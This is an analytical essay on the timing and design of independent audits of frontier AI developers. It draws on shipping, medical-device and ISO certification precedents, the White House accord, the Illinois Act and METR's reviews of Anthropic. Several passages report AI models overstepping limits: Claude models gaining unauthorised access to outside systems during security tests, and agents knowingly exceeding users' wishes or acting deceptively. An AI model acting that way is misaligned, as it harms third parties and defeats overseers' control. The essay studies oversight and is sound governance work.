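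For controls that depend on people, the bound may be too favourable to the developer, because the formula assumes that the occasions are comparable and independent. A developer could raise its count from 3 to 30 by including minor updates and releases to its own staff. The added entries would help to show whether people remember to ask for a signature, but they would be much weaker evidence of whether the signatory would refuse one when a test result was worrying and a competitor had just launched a better model. One documented refusal under those conditions might be more informative than the other 29 entries together.

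Time still matters because a longer period tests a control on more varied cases. If a company removed 59 former employees' access during one round of layoffs, the same two administrators probably did all the work from one list in one week. Fifty-nine removals over six months would involve different managers and some awkward cases, such as a contractor nobody had told the administrators about. An assessor could therefore ask to see each frequent control work a minimum number of times, spread over at least three months. Releases are too infrequent for any reasonable wait to produce enough cases, so she would do better to examine every one in detail.

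### Controls that almost never operate

A developer may never have to withdraw a model in an emergency. One that has not done so after one year will probably still not have done so after five. If no event triggers a control during a SOC 2 observation period, the accountant can report only that the control did not operate.

The shipping industry has the same difficulty with lifeboats and fire pumps, so under IMO's *ISM Code* (2018), companies should run emergency drills and regularly test stand-by equipment. Auditors following the IACS rules also watch drills during ship visits where appropriate, so they don't have to rely on the log alone.

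In an AI version, the assessor might choose the day without warning and give the manager on duty a realistic report that a publicly available model was helping someone build a weapon. She would time how long the report took to reach someone with authority to act and how long that person took to decide. She would then check whether the model stopped running everywhere, including on the platforms of cloud companies that resell it, and whether an older model could take over. The company could limit disruption to customers by switching off only a small share of its traffic. Malta's scheme required a similar ability, since each certified system needed a "technical administrator" who could halt it and go back to an earlier model, which meant keeping copies of earlier models. A drill would show whether those copies still worked.

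AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires retesting four times a year. At that pace, a year of successful drills would put the bound at 53%. A year of successful monthly drills would lower it to 22%. An engineer could run the switch-over 59 times in one afternoon, but the results would mostly show whether it worked under that afternoon's conditions.

Drills are also better evidence of ability than of willingness, because the company loses no revenue in one. To judge willingness, the assessor has to look at real decisions in which the company gave something up, such as delaying a launch or switching off a feature after complaints. These cases are imperfect substitutes, but most developers will have a few.

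### New developers and provisional certificates

The obvious objection to a minimum period is that it shuts out new companies. If customers or the law require a certificate, and the certificate requires an operating record, a start-up cannot sell its first model and so cannot build the record. In AI, such a rule would mostly protect the few developers that already have a record.

Shipping had to solve this problem because a ship may not trade without certificates. A new company can get an interim document of compliance for up to 12 months. It must already have a safety system that meets the Code's basic objectives, and it must show how it will meet the full requirements before the document expires. A new ship can get an interim certificate for up to six months, which the government may extend by six more in special cases. The company must have plans to audit the ship internally within three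 months, and the officers must know the system before they sail. Auditors look at plans for the interim document and at three months of records for the full one, according to *Types of ISM Code Verifications*, a table from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

An established company also needs an interim document when it adds a new type of ship. Years of running oil tankers do not count as experience with passenger ferries. A similar rule for AI might require a developer with a long record in chatbots to start again with a provisional certificate when it first sells agents that operate customers' computers.

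A provisional certificate should not be an easy way to avoid the full assessment. The car industry has tightened its rules on this. Certifiers could once shorten the main audit by up to half when a factory moved from a letter of conformance to a certificate. The sixth edition of the rules limits the reduction to 30%, according to BSI's *IATF Rules 6 New Requirement*.

These arrangements answer the complaint about exclusion fairly well. They do less to protect the public, because a ship with an interim certificate can carry as many passengers as any other, even though this is when least is known about how its owner behaves. A start-up's first model might likewise be as dangerous as an established company's tenth. A provisional AI certificate could reasonably come with limits that a ship's lacks, such as a cap on the number of users, a ban on publishing the model's weights, or extra outside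 testing before each release.

The imaginary developer that began work under its procedures on 1 February 2027 could have such a certificate by 1 March, two weeks before its first release. By then the assessor would have read the procedures, interviewed the staff who must follow them and tried to get an unsigned release past the deployment software. When the certificate expired a year later, the company would have made about four major releases, reviewed access to its model weights 12 times and, if it practised every quarter, held four withdrawal drills. Even with a perfect record, the upper bound on the failure rate for release sign-off would still be 53%. The assessor's decision on a full certificate would therefore depend heavily on the software's block on unsigned releases and on what the signatory did at the hardest of the four releases to approve.

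## The view that assessment should begin at once

A provisional certificate lets a new company operate while it builds a record, but the full assessment can still be as much as a year away. Some people want an outside assessor to start as soon as a developer has a dangerous model to examine, and to report whatever the evidence supports at that point.

Supporters of immediate assessment argue mainly that a waiting period does not reduce the danger. Suppose a rule required six months of records before any assessment. If the developer may release models during those months, the public will use them without an outside check while staff have the least practice with their own procedures. If it may not release models, the record will contain no release decisions. Waiting makes more sense for a parts factory, which can recall a faulty batch, than for an AI developer, which cannot recall a model after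 someone has stolen its weights.

Serious incidents can also happen before release. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. These incidents would not have appeared in a record of the models' public use.

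How the fourth case came to light is perhaps the best evidence for starting early. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed, which contained another incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. An assessor who had asked in July for six months of incident logs would not have seen the January break-in, and waiting another six months would not have helped unless someone searched the transcripts again.

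Staff, not METR, found the incident, and they found it because they had to hand over evidence. An internal auditor who asked for the same transcripts might have had the same effect. Bringing in outsiders also has risks, since a single outside partner had built all four tests.

An early assessor can also improve controls while they are still easy to change. In the first week, she can ask the engineers to make the deployment software record who approved which version of a model, and when. If she arrives a year later and the software never stored this information, nobody can recreate it. Early assessment can also improve a company's written arguments. When METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the section did not support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed.

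The last argument is that a first assessment gives later ones something to compare with. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered a single month, from 16 February to 16 March. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. If METR scores incidents the same way next year, it can tell whether they have become worse.

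Delaying a baseline is also a bigger problem when models improve quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By that estimate, waiting a year now means missing about as much progress as waiting two years did then.

Product law also includes assessments made without an operating record. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before they are sold.

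### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. The text fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to set up:

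- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
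- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is voluntary. The president called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

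The phrase "operating as intended" describes operating effectiveness, which accountants judge only over an observation period. The accord sets no such period and does not require a completed internal audit first. An auditor who reported within a few weeks could offer little more than a design assessment, which is less than the accord requires.

The accord had no deadlines either until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The table combines the White House statement, as quoted by CNA, with the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column assumes that a company completes each step on the last day allowed.

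| Deadline | Commitment | What the external auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Whatever procedures the company already has, and the plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Standards adopted that day, and one month of the internal team's work |
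| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The same |
| None | Finish an external audit | |

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, and she would have no agreed minimum against which to judge its controls. When the board committee met on 31 January, it would be reviewing compliance with standards issued that day.

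This order is less odd if the auditor's first job is to criticise the draft standards, though nobody has said this is the plan. Criticising them would be a good use of January, since a vague standard is easier to fix before staff have built software around it.

The accord requires an early start but, as Stan points out, sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline and still have no audit report at the end of 2027. The missing date also leaves a careful auditor free to watch the controls for six months before she gives an opinion.

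The wording also changed. In September the signatories agreed to work with an "auditor or evaluator" who would assess their controls, and in December to hire an "external auditor to monitor model safety". The change may be loose drafting, but an accounting firm that checks whether staff follow a procedure would produce a very different report from a laboratory that tests a model.

Each company will also write its own minimum standards, at least at first, so "operating as intended" will mean as that company intended. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on common standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

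### The Illinois Act

Illinois has taken a slower but legally binding route. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

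Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must implement, follow and publish a safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework must cover subjects including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and the developer's own use of its models (BillTrack50). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

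The incident reports may be more useful to an auditor than the framework. A state agency holds them and knows when they arrived, so a developer cannot backdate one without being noticed. The auditor can compare them with the developer's own log and ask about anything that appears in only one.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Yearly audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Act does not require a minimum operating history before the first audit. The history available to the first auditor therefore depends on when developers must start following a framework, and law firms give different accounts of when that is.

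Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty to disclose safety practices as part of an Act that takes effect in January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) states that "certain obligations", including the audit, start a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) states that "many substantive compliance obligations" start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed, gives 2028 as the start date for both audits and transparency reporting.

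These accounts may be compatible, because the framework is a separate duty from transparency reports, which a developer publishes before it releases a new or substantially changed model. The framework could apply from 2027 and the reports from 2028. But a developer could also read the summaries as postponing nearly everything to 2028, and the difference is large for an auditor. The table uses the earlier estimate of one major release every 110 days.

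| Case | Framework duty begins | Audit duty begins | Record required by Illinois law at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, early reading | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 12 months, with about three major releases |
| Large developer, late reading | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | None |
| Developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 April 2029 | 90 days, perhaps with no major release |

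The last row follows from the revenue test, which uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, as McDermott explains. In every row the record would be longer if the auditor started later in the year.

California has required the largest developers to publish and follow frameworks since January 2026, so by the first Illinois audit they should have about two years of evidence under a similar law. An auditor could use the older evidence to judge how reliably staff follow the rules, even if only later conduct could break Illinois law. The late reading matters more for a company that writes a framework only when a statute requires it.

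Skadden regards the delay before the audits as time for developers to build compliance programmes. Developers have almost 18 months between signature and the first audit, but they need not prove that they used the time. A thin record will probably limit what the auditor can conclude. Hooper Lundy says the audits must follow accepted auditing standards, and an auditor bound by such standards should not give an opinion that the evidence cannot support. If a developer has made no release since its duty began, the auditor can assess only the design of its release procedure.

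### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has already assessed a frontier developer without requiring any qualifying period. In August 2026 Anthropic finished a risk report on its models as of 15 July, including one that only its own staff could use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports its case partly with experience from its earlier models, so it was itself relying on a track record.

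Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after seeing the company's comments, but none changed its conclusions.

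The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence would suggest.

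A longer operating record would have done little to change the main conclusion. If the risk is low because a model is not yet capable of causing a catastrophe, another year without one is no reason to expect that a more capable successor would be equally harmless. An early review was well suited to judging whether the model had that capability. It was poorly suited to judging whether Anthropic's controls worked day to day, because the reviewers had only the company's account of them. Jurkovic and colleagues could find weak points in that account but could not check a sample of alerts to see how staff had handled each one.

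METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the report's section on automated research. It received internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR reached this finding, an awkward one for a developer, within four months of the date the report covered.

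However, the public cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed of the company's progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions as necessary to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, but accepted that they make the work harder to check.

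Neither review is a fair test of how early assessment would work at a new company. Anthropic had followed some version of its framework for about three years and had written a long report for METR to criticise, and METR had reviewed several earlier sections. At a start-up with no risk report and two weeks of logs, the same reviewers would have had to rely almost entirely on their own tests of the model.

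### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that a team from the outside evaluator METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

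Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Highest, so far only METR | Much of what an employee sees | Similar to the middle level |

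SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has also promised to embed evaluators, but does not give the terms. The terms will matter, since Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. METR has proposed that developers in general allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

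Embedded evaluators reduce the need to choose between an early assessment and a long record. They can start in the first week and still be present when a launch date slips or a test result arrives late. They can also see drafts and arguments that don't appear in the minutes.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its plan to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and draw on decades of experience. He would treat METR's work as a pilot. His company sells security services, but his point about numbers still holds, and the obvious remedy is to examine a few important controls properly.

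Bank examiners also work for the state, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for this work, although the companies it evaluates have given it access to models and free computing credits, as NDTV reports. METR still depends somewhat on these companies, because they can withdraw access that its research needs. It contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence that this dependence has not silenced it.

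### Objections from an auditor and an economist

METR is unusually well qualified, but the accord does not require other companies to choose an assessor like it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside checks on the assessors' work.

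Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and certified Anthropic's management system. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring Schellman business and keep out some of its competitors. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and California has begun to fill it. Laws signed there in October create a process for validating AI auditors.

One of her examples directly challenges the case for starting early. If a firm helped to design the controls it later examines, she writes, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny". But helping to improve controls is meant to be one of an early assessor's main tasks. The certification rules for management systems avoid a similar conflict by barring certifiers from their clients' internal audits. A less drastic solution is for the assessor to describe the fault and leave the remedy to the company. The assessor might report that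 an engineer can release a model without a signature, but not write the software that would prevent it. Describing a fault and designing its remedy will sometimes be hard to separate, especially when six evaluators share an office with the people they assess. In those cases, a developer could ask a different body to judge whether the repaired controls work.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl worries about competition between auditors. He is an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, and he has no evident business interest in auditing. He was criticising a proposal from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. Under the proposal, the government would license private verifiers, and developers who passed their checks would gain some protection from lawsuits. He argues that a verifier that demanded more than the legal minimum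 would lose clients to a faster and cheaper one. He compares this with the years before 2008, when banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top grade, the bank could take it to another agency.

Randomly assigning verifiers to developers would stop this shopping around, but Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition that Fathom hopes will improve the science of testing. He adds that customers may not correct the problem, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. A buyer might even prefer a lenient verifier if it meant more features.

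This criticism applies more strongly to the accord than to Fathom's plan, because the accord does not license auditors and so cannot revoke a bad auditor's licence. The accord also offers developers less, because passing an audit brings no legal protection. But the signatories expect their four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, and a company that can announce a favourable audit will gain something even if the audit was shallow.

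Most of this would be just as true of an audit carried out after a year. An incompetent assessor does not become competent by waiting, and a developer can shop for a lenient one at any time. Speed is the exception, because a fixed observation period is one of the few parts of an audit that a cheap firm cannot shorten to win a client. Dropping it gives firms another way to compete on speed rather than quality. Those who want to start at once need some other way to prevent an early report from being mistaken for a thorough one.

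### An early report without a certificate

Advocates of immediate assessment usually reply that an early report should claim less. It could be labelled a design assessment, like an accountant's Type 1 report, and it would carry no certificate. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify, would serve a similar purpose.

The imaginary developer that begins work under its procedures on 1 February 2027 could receive such a report on 26 February. The assessor would list the procedures she read, the staff she interviewed and the model version she tested. Suppose the software blocked her attempt to release a model without a signature, but she found that nobody could sign while the responsible manager was on leave. She would report both facts, state that she had seen no real release decision, and set a date to return soon after the first launch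 on 15 March. The report would give the company an early chance to name a deputy, but would not come with a badge for its website.

Such a report would satisfy much of what Desai asks for, since she wants assessors to state plainly what they examined and what they left out. It also weakens Scholl's objection a little, because a developer has less reason to look for a lenient assessor if there is no certificate to gain. Jurkovic and colleagues show that the format is practical. Their review begins by describing the evidence they had, the terms they worked under and Anthropic's power to block publication.

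These labels only help people who read them, though. A developer could quote the refusal of the unsigned release and leave out the rest, or announce that independent auditors had "assessed" its controls. The contract could reduce this risk by letting the assessor publish the whole report and correct any misleading summary. The board committee should be harder to mislead, because it will receive the report itself. If it meets on 31 January and hears from an auditor hired on 31 December, it should ask which controls she has seen people use and when she will be able to report on the others.

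## Whether a good record predicts safer products

Those who want six months of logs and those who want a finished audit cycle both assume that a developer that consistently follows good procedures will tend to produce safer models. If that is wrong, a long record is mostly evidence of good record-keeping. Hardly anyone has tested the assumption on AI developers, but there is evidence from medical software, factories and other workplaces.

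A good record could predict safer products for two reasons. Following the procedures might itself make products safer, or companies that were already careful might be more likely to keep good records, which economists call selection. An assessor deciding whom to trust can use a record in either case. A government that requires every developer to keep one gains only if the procedures themselves make products safer, because careless companies will also have records under that rule.

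### The FDA's attempt to approve companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a medical device by examining the device itself. This works poorly for software, because its makers change it every few weeks or months. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot to test whether it could also examine the company, and then give a trusted company's products a lighter review or none.

FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes a planned appraisal lasting two to five days. A team would interview clinical and technical staff, sample the company's products and study the measures the company used to monitor itself, such as the number of critical bugs that customers reported. The team would look for excellence in product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture". The company would choose its own measures and which business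 unit to put forward, so it would have considerable freedom to present itself favorably. After the appraisal, the company would send the agency regular summaries, perhaps every quarter.

There were to be two levels of approval, and a company had to show excellence in all five areas to reach either.

| Level | Track record | What the company could sell without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, possibly none | Certain lower-risk software |
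| 2 | Proven in developing, delivering and maintaining products | Certain lower-risk and moderate-risk software |

A company that had never sold a medical device could therefore apply at once and would earn more freedom as it built a longer history. An AI regulator could do something similar by letting a new developer release small updates without an outside check and extending that permission as its record grew.

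Nine companies took part in the pilot. The number had more to do with a rule that federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more respondents the same questions than with statistics. The agency did not plan to award either level during its 2019 tests, and it ended the pilot without implementing the scheme.

FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, describes two sets of tests. In the first, reviewers returned to past applications and replaced some of the usual documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. They could work with either a simple statement that the company was precertified or a full account of the appraisal, but a partial account raised more questions than it answered. In the second, the agency planned to compare its normal decisions on new products with decisions based on mock files built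 around an appraisal. Few products were available, partly because the agency had limited this test to one legal route for novel devices.

One finding supports the case for an operating record: the agency learned more from measures showing that a company's processes worked, and kept working, than from the written procedures alone. The appraisers also saw a difference between companies that could show staff followed a protocol and more mature ones that could name a time when their data had led them to change a device.

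The agency was much less confident that it could skip reviewing the product. It concluded that appraising the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted more work before naming any that could rely on an appraisal alone. Frontier models are novel and some are high-risk, so by the same reasoning a developer's record might shorten an outside review of its next model but should not replace the tests for dangerous abilities.

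The pilot did not establish whether better-run companies made safer software. The idea that they do is a premise of the final report, which does not compare appraisal results with later malfunctions or injuries. Such a comparison would have been difficult. The first appraisals had no criteria fixed in advance, so their results were too vague for regulatory decisions, and the agency gathered 250 measures from companies, published research and other sources. The nine volunteer companies were also too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

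The agency stopped mainly for legal reasons. It could not require participants to provide more information than existing law demanded, and any special rules it wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from other companies. It concluded that the scheme needed new legislation. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority, and felt vindicated. The pilot ended before the agency could find out whether companies with good records make safer products, so its end is weak evidence against trusting those companies.

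### Injuries at certified workplaces

Workplace injuries are easier to study because thousands of workplaces hold certificates and injuries are common enough to count. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, some of which adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business than similar companies. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

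ISO 9001 is mainly about consistent products, so this is not a strong test of whether safety procedures work. The result on survival is still a useful warning, because a company can build a long record by being well managed without being much safer than its rivals.

OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is a closer comparison. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines certifiers' data for 1995 to 2016 with official American injury figures. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) follows Danish workplaces from 2010 to 2018.

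Both had to separate selection from the effect of certification. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 8 to 6 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at similar uncertified ones. The certified group started 2 injuries lower, which is selection. Its rate then fell by 2 while the other group's fell by 1, so certification might account for a drop of about 1. Matching similar workplaces matters because certificates can be most common in dangerous industries, which would make certified companies look worse than they are.

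| | Viswanathan and colleagues | Dyreborg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | Certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones | 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones |
| Difference before certification | Fewer injuries and illnesses | 14% fewer severe accidents, two years before |
| Change afterwards | 20% fewer injury and illness cases | No further fall after three years |

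In the American data, cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work fell by 24%. In Denmark, the rate of severe accidents at certified workplaces was 0.86 times that of the comparison group two years before certification and 0.85 times three years after it (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.97). A 24% fall would have lowered the ratio from 0.86 to about 0.65, which is below that interval, so chance alone probably does not explain why the studies disagree. Differences in reporting might, since certification can encourage staff to report more injuries or give managers a reason to hide them.

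The Danish result has two possible explanations, and Dyreborg and colleagues could not tell which was right. Safer workplaces may have chosen to get certified, or workplaces may have become safer while they prepared for the certifier. If preparation was the cause, the standard improved safety before anyone issued a certificate, which would support the case for a full audit cycle.

Both studies support the more modest claim that certified workplaces are safer on average. But a 14% difference is much more useful to an insurer with thousands of clients than to someone judging a single company, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Certification to this standard is also voluntary, whereas Illinois will require every large developer to be audited from 2028. When the law requires an audit, having been audited no longer distinguishes the careful developers, so readers will have to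 look at what the auditors found.

### Certificates without daily practice

Certified companies differ a great deal in how seriously they take the standard. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied this for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They counted implementation as low where a company spent little time or money maintaining and updating its system, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains. Those companies' environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of uncertified companies. Facilities that implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones, but across the whole sample certification made no significant difference.

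The cleaner facilities could be identified by how people used the system, but not by the certificate alone. This is probably the best argument in the research for asking to see an operating record. The reason for the link is unclear, since managers who keep their procedures up to date may also care more about pollution.

The wider research on ISO 14001 is less encouraging than it looks because of how researchers measured success. Of 94 peer-reviewed studies published by 2015, about 81% relied on people's perceptions, most often those of environmental managers, who had usually helped to introduce the standard. Only about 14% used databases of environmental impacts, such as official registers of toxic releases. The table shows, for some of the outcomes, the share of studies that found a significant benefit.

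| Outcome | Studies | Share finding a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | 14 | 100% |
| Rigour of environmental practices | 20 | 95% |
| Image and relations with outsiders | 22 | 91% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

Studies nearly always find benefits for management practices and reputation, but find them much less reliably for air and water. Journals may prefer positive results, and the studies vary too much for the percentages to estimate how well the standard works. Still, an assessor of an AI developer should expect a similar gap between better management and safer products. Staff may sincerely report that a new procedure has made their work more rigorous even though the models are no safer.

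Eight of the 94 studies considered how long companies had been certified. Most found the standard more effective, and more a part of daily work, at companies that had held the certificate longer. This gives some support for valuing a long history, although companies that got little from the standard may have dropped it. The finding also concerns time after certification, so it supports repeated surveillance audits more than a long wait before the first certificate.

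### The Delve allegations

The injury studies could draw on official data, but an assessor of an AI developer will mostly read the company's own files, and a fabricated record has no predictive value.

The compliance start-up Delve is accused of more than inventing tests and board meetings. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (IANS Research, 2026) reports the accusers' claims that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports described controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or tests of incident response. The American Bazaar also reports the claim that virtually all of Delve's clients went through the same two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Clients allegedly had to choose between adopting the invented evidence and doing most of the work by hand.

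A twelve-month observation period is no more useful to the reader than a three-month one if the auditor writes her conclusions in the second month. A minimum period slows a lenient auditor only if she waits for it to end. A customer with enough bargaining power could check whether she waited by asking when she drafted the conclusions and when she received the last of the evidence.

Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the alleged ready-made evidence was a set of standard templates. An accountant who signed without testing anything would bear at least as much blame as the company that prepared the files.

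DeepDelver, the anonymous group behind the accusations against Delve, says the affair began with an email telling a few hundred clients that the company had leaked their audit reports. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, Delve's chief executive has called the source a hacker rather than a whistleblower. The start-up investor Y Combinator has since cut ties with Delve, and a class action has followed, but no Delve insider has come forward by name, the article reports. The main claims are still disputed.

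Even the possibility of ready-made evidence makes a clean record worth less. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones but only 30% of the careless ones could show an assessor six clean months. The chance that a developer with a clean record is careful would then be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If 80% of careless developers could show a clean record by buying convincing evidence, the chance would fall to 53%. Asking for twelve months of history instead of six would help only if the longer record were harder to fake.

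### The missing evidence on AI developers

No published study appears to compare AI developers' operating records with the safety of their models, and no published outside review appears to check, rule by rule, whether a frontier developer followed its own safety framework.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance during its first year under its framework. METR's 2026 reviews were external, but they assessed whether Anthropic had shown that its models posed little risk. METR came closest to assessing compliance when it found that the July models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold, since a framework's duties usually depend on such thresholds. But that was a disagreement about how to judge a model, and it does not show whether staff skipped a required step.

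The results from factories may not apply to AI. A rule requiring a guard on a saw directly reduces the danger. Most release procedures work less directly, by requiring staff to test a model and respond to the results. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company can follow every rule and still release an unsafe model. Controls on who can reach the model's weights are more like the saw guard, because removing a former employee's access immediately closes one route to theft. An operating record is therefore likely to be better evidence of a developer's security than of how its next model will behave.

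Incident counts are a poor way to check whether a good record predicts safer products. Anthropic learned of its models' break-ins only by reviewing its own transcripts, and a developer that never looked would have reported none. Incident counts could therefore make the more careful company look worse, at least until outsiders can detect incidents themselves.

### A study that could supply it

Ten developers could give a research team access to their records. The team would score each major release on what an internal auditor checks, such as whether the safety tests finished before the launch. The scorers would not see how well the model had performed.

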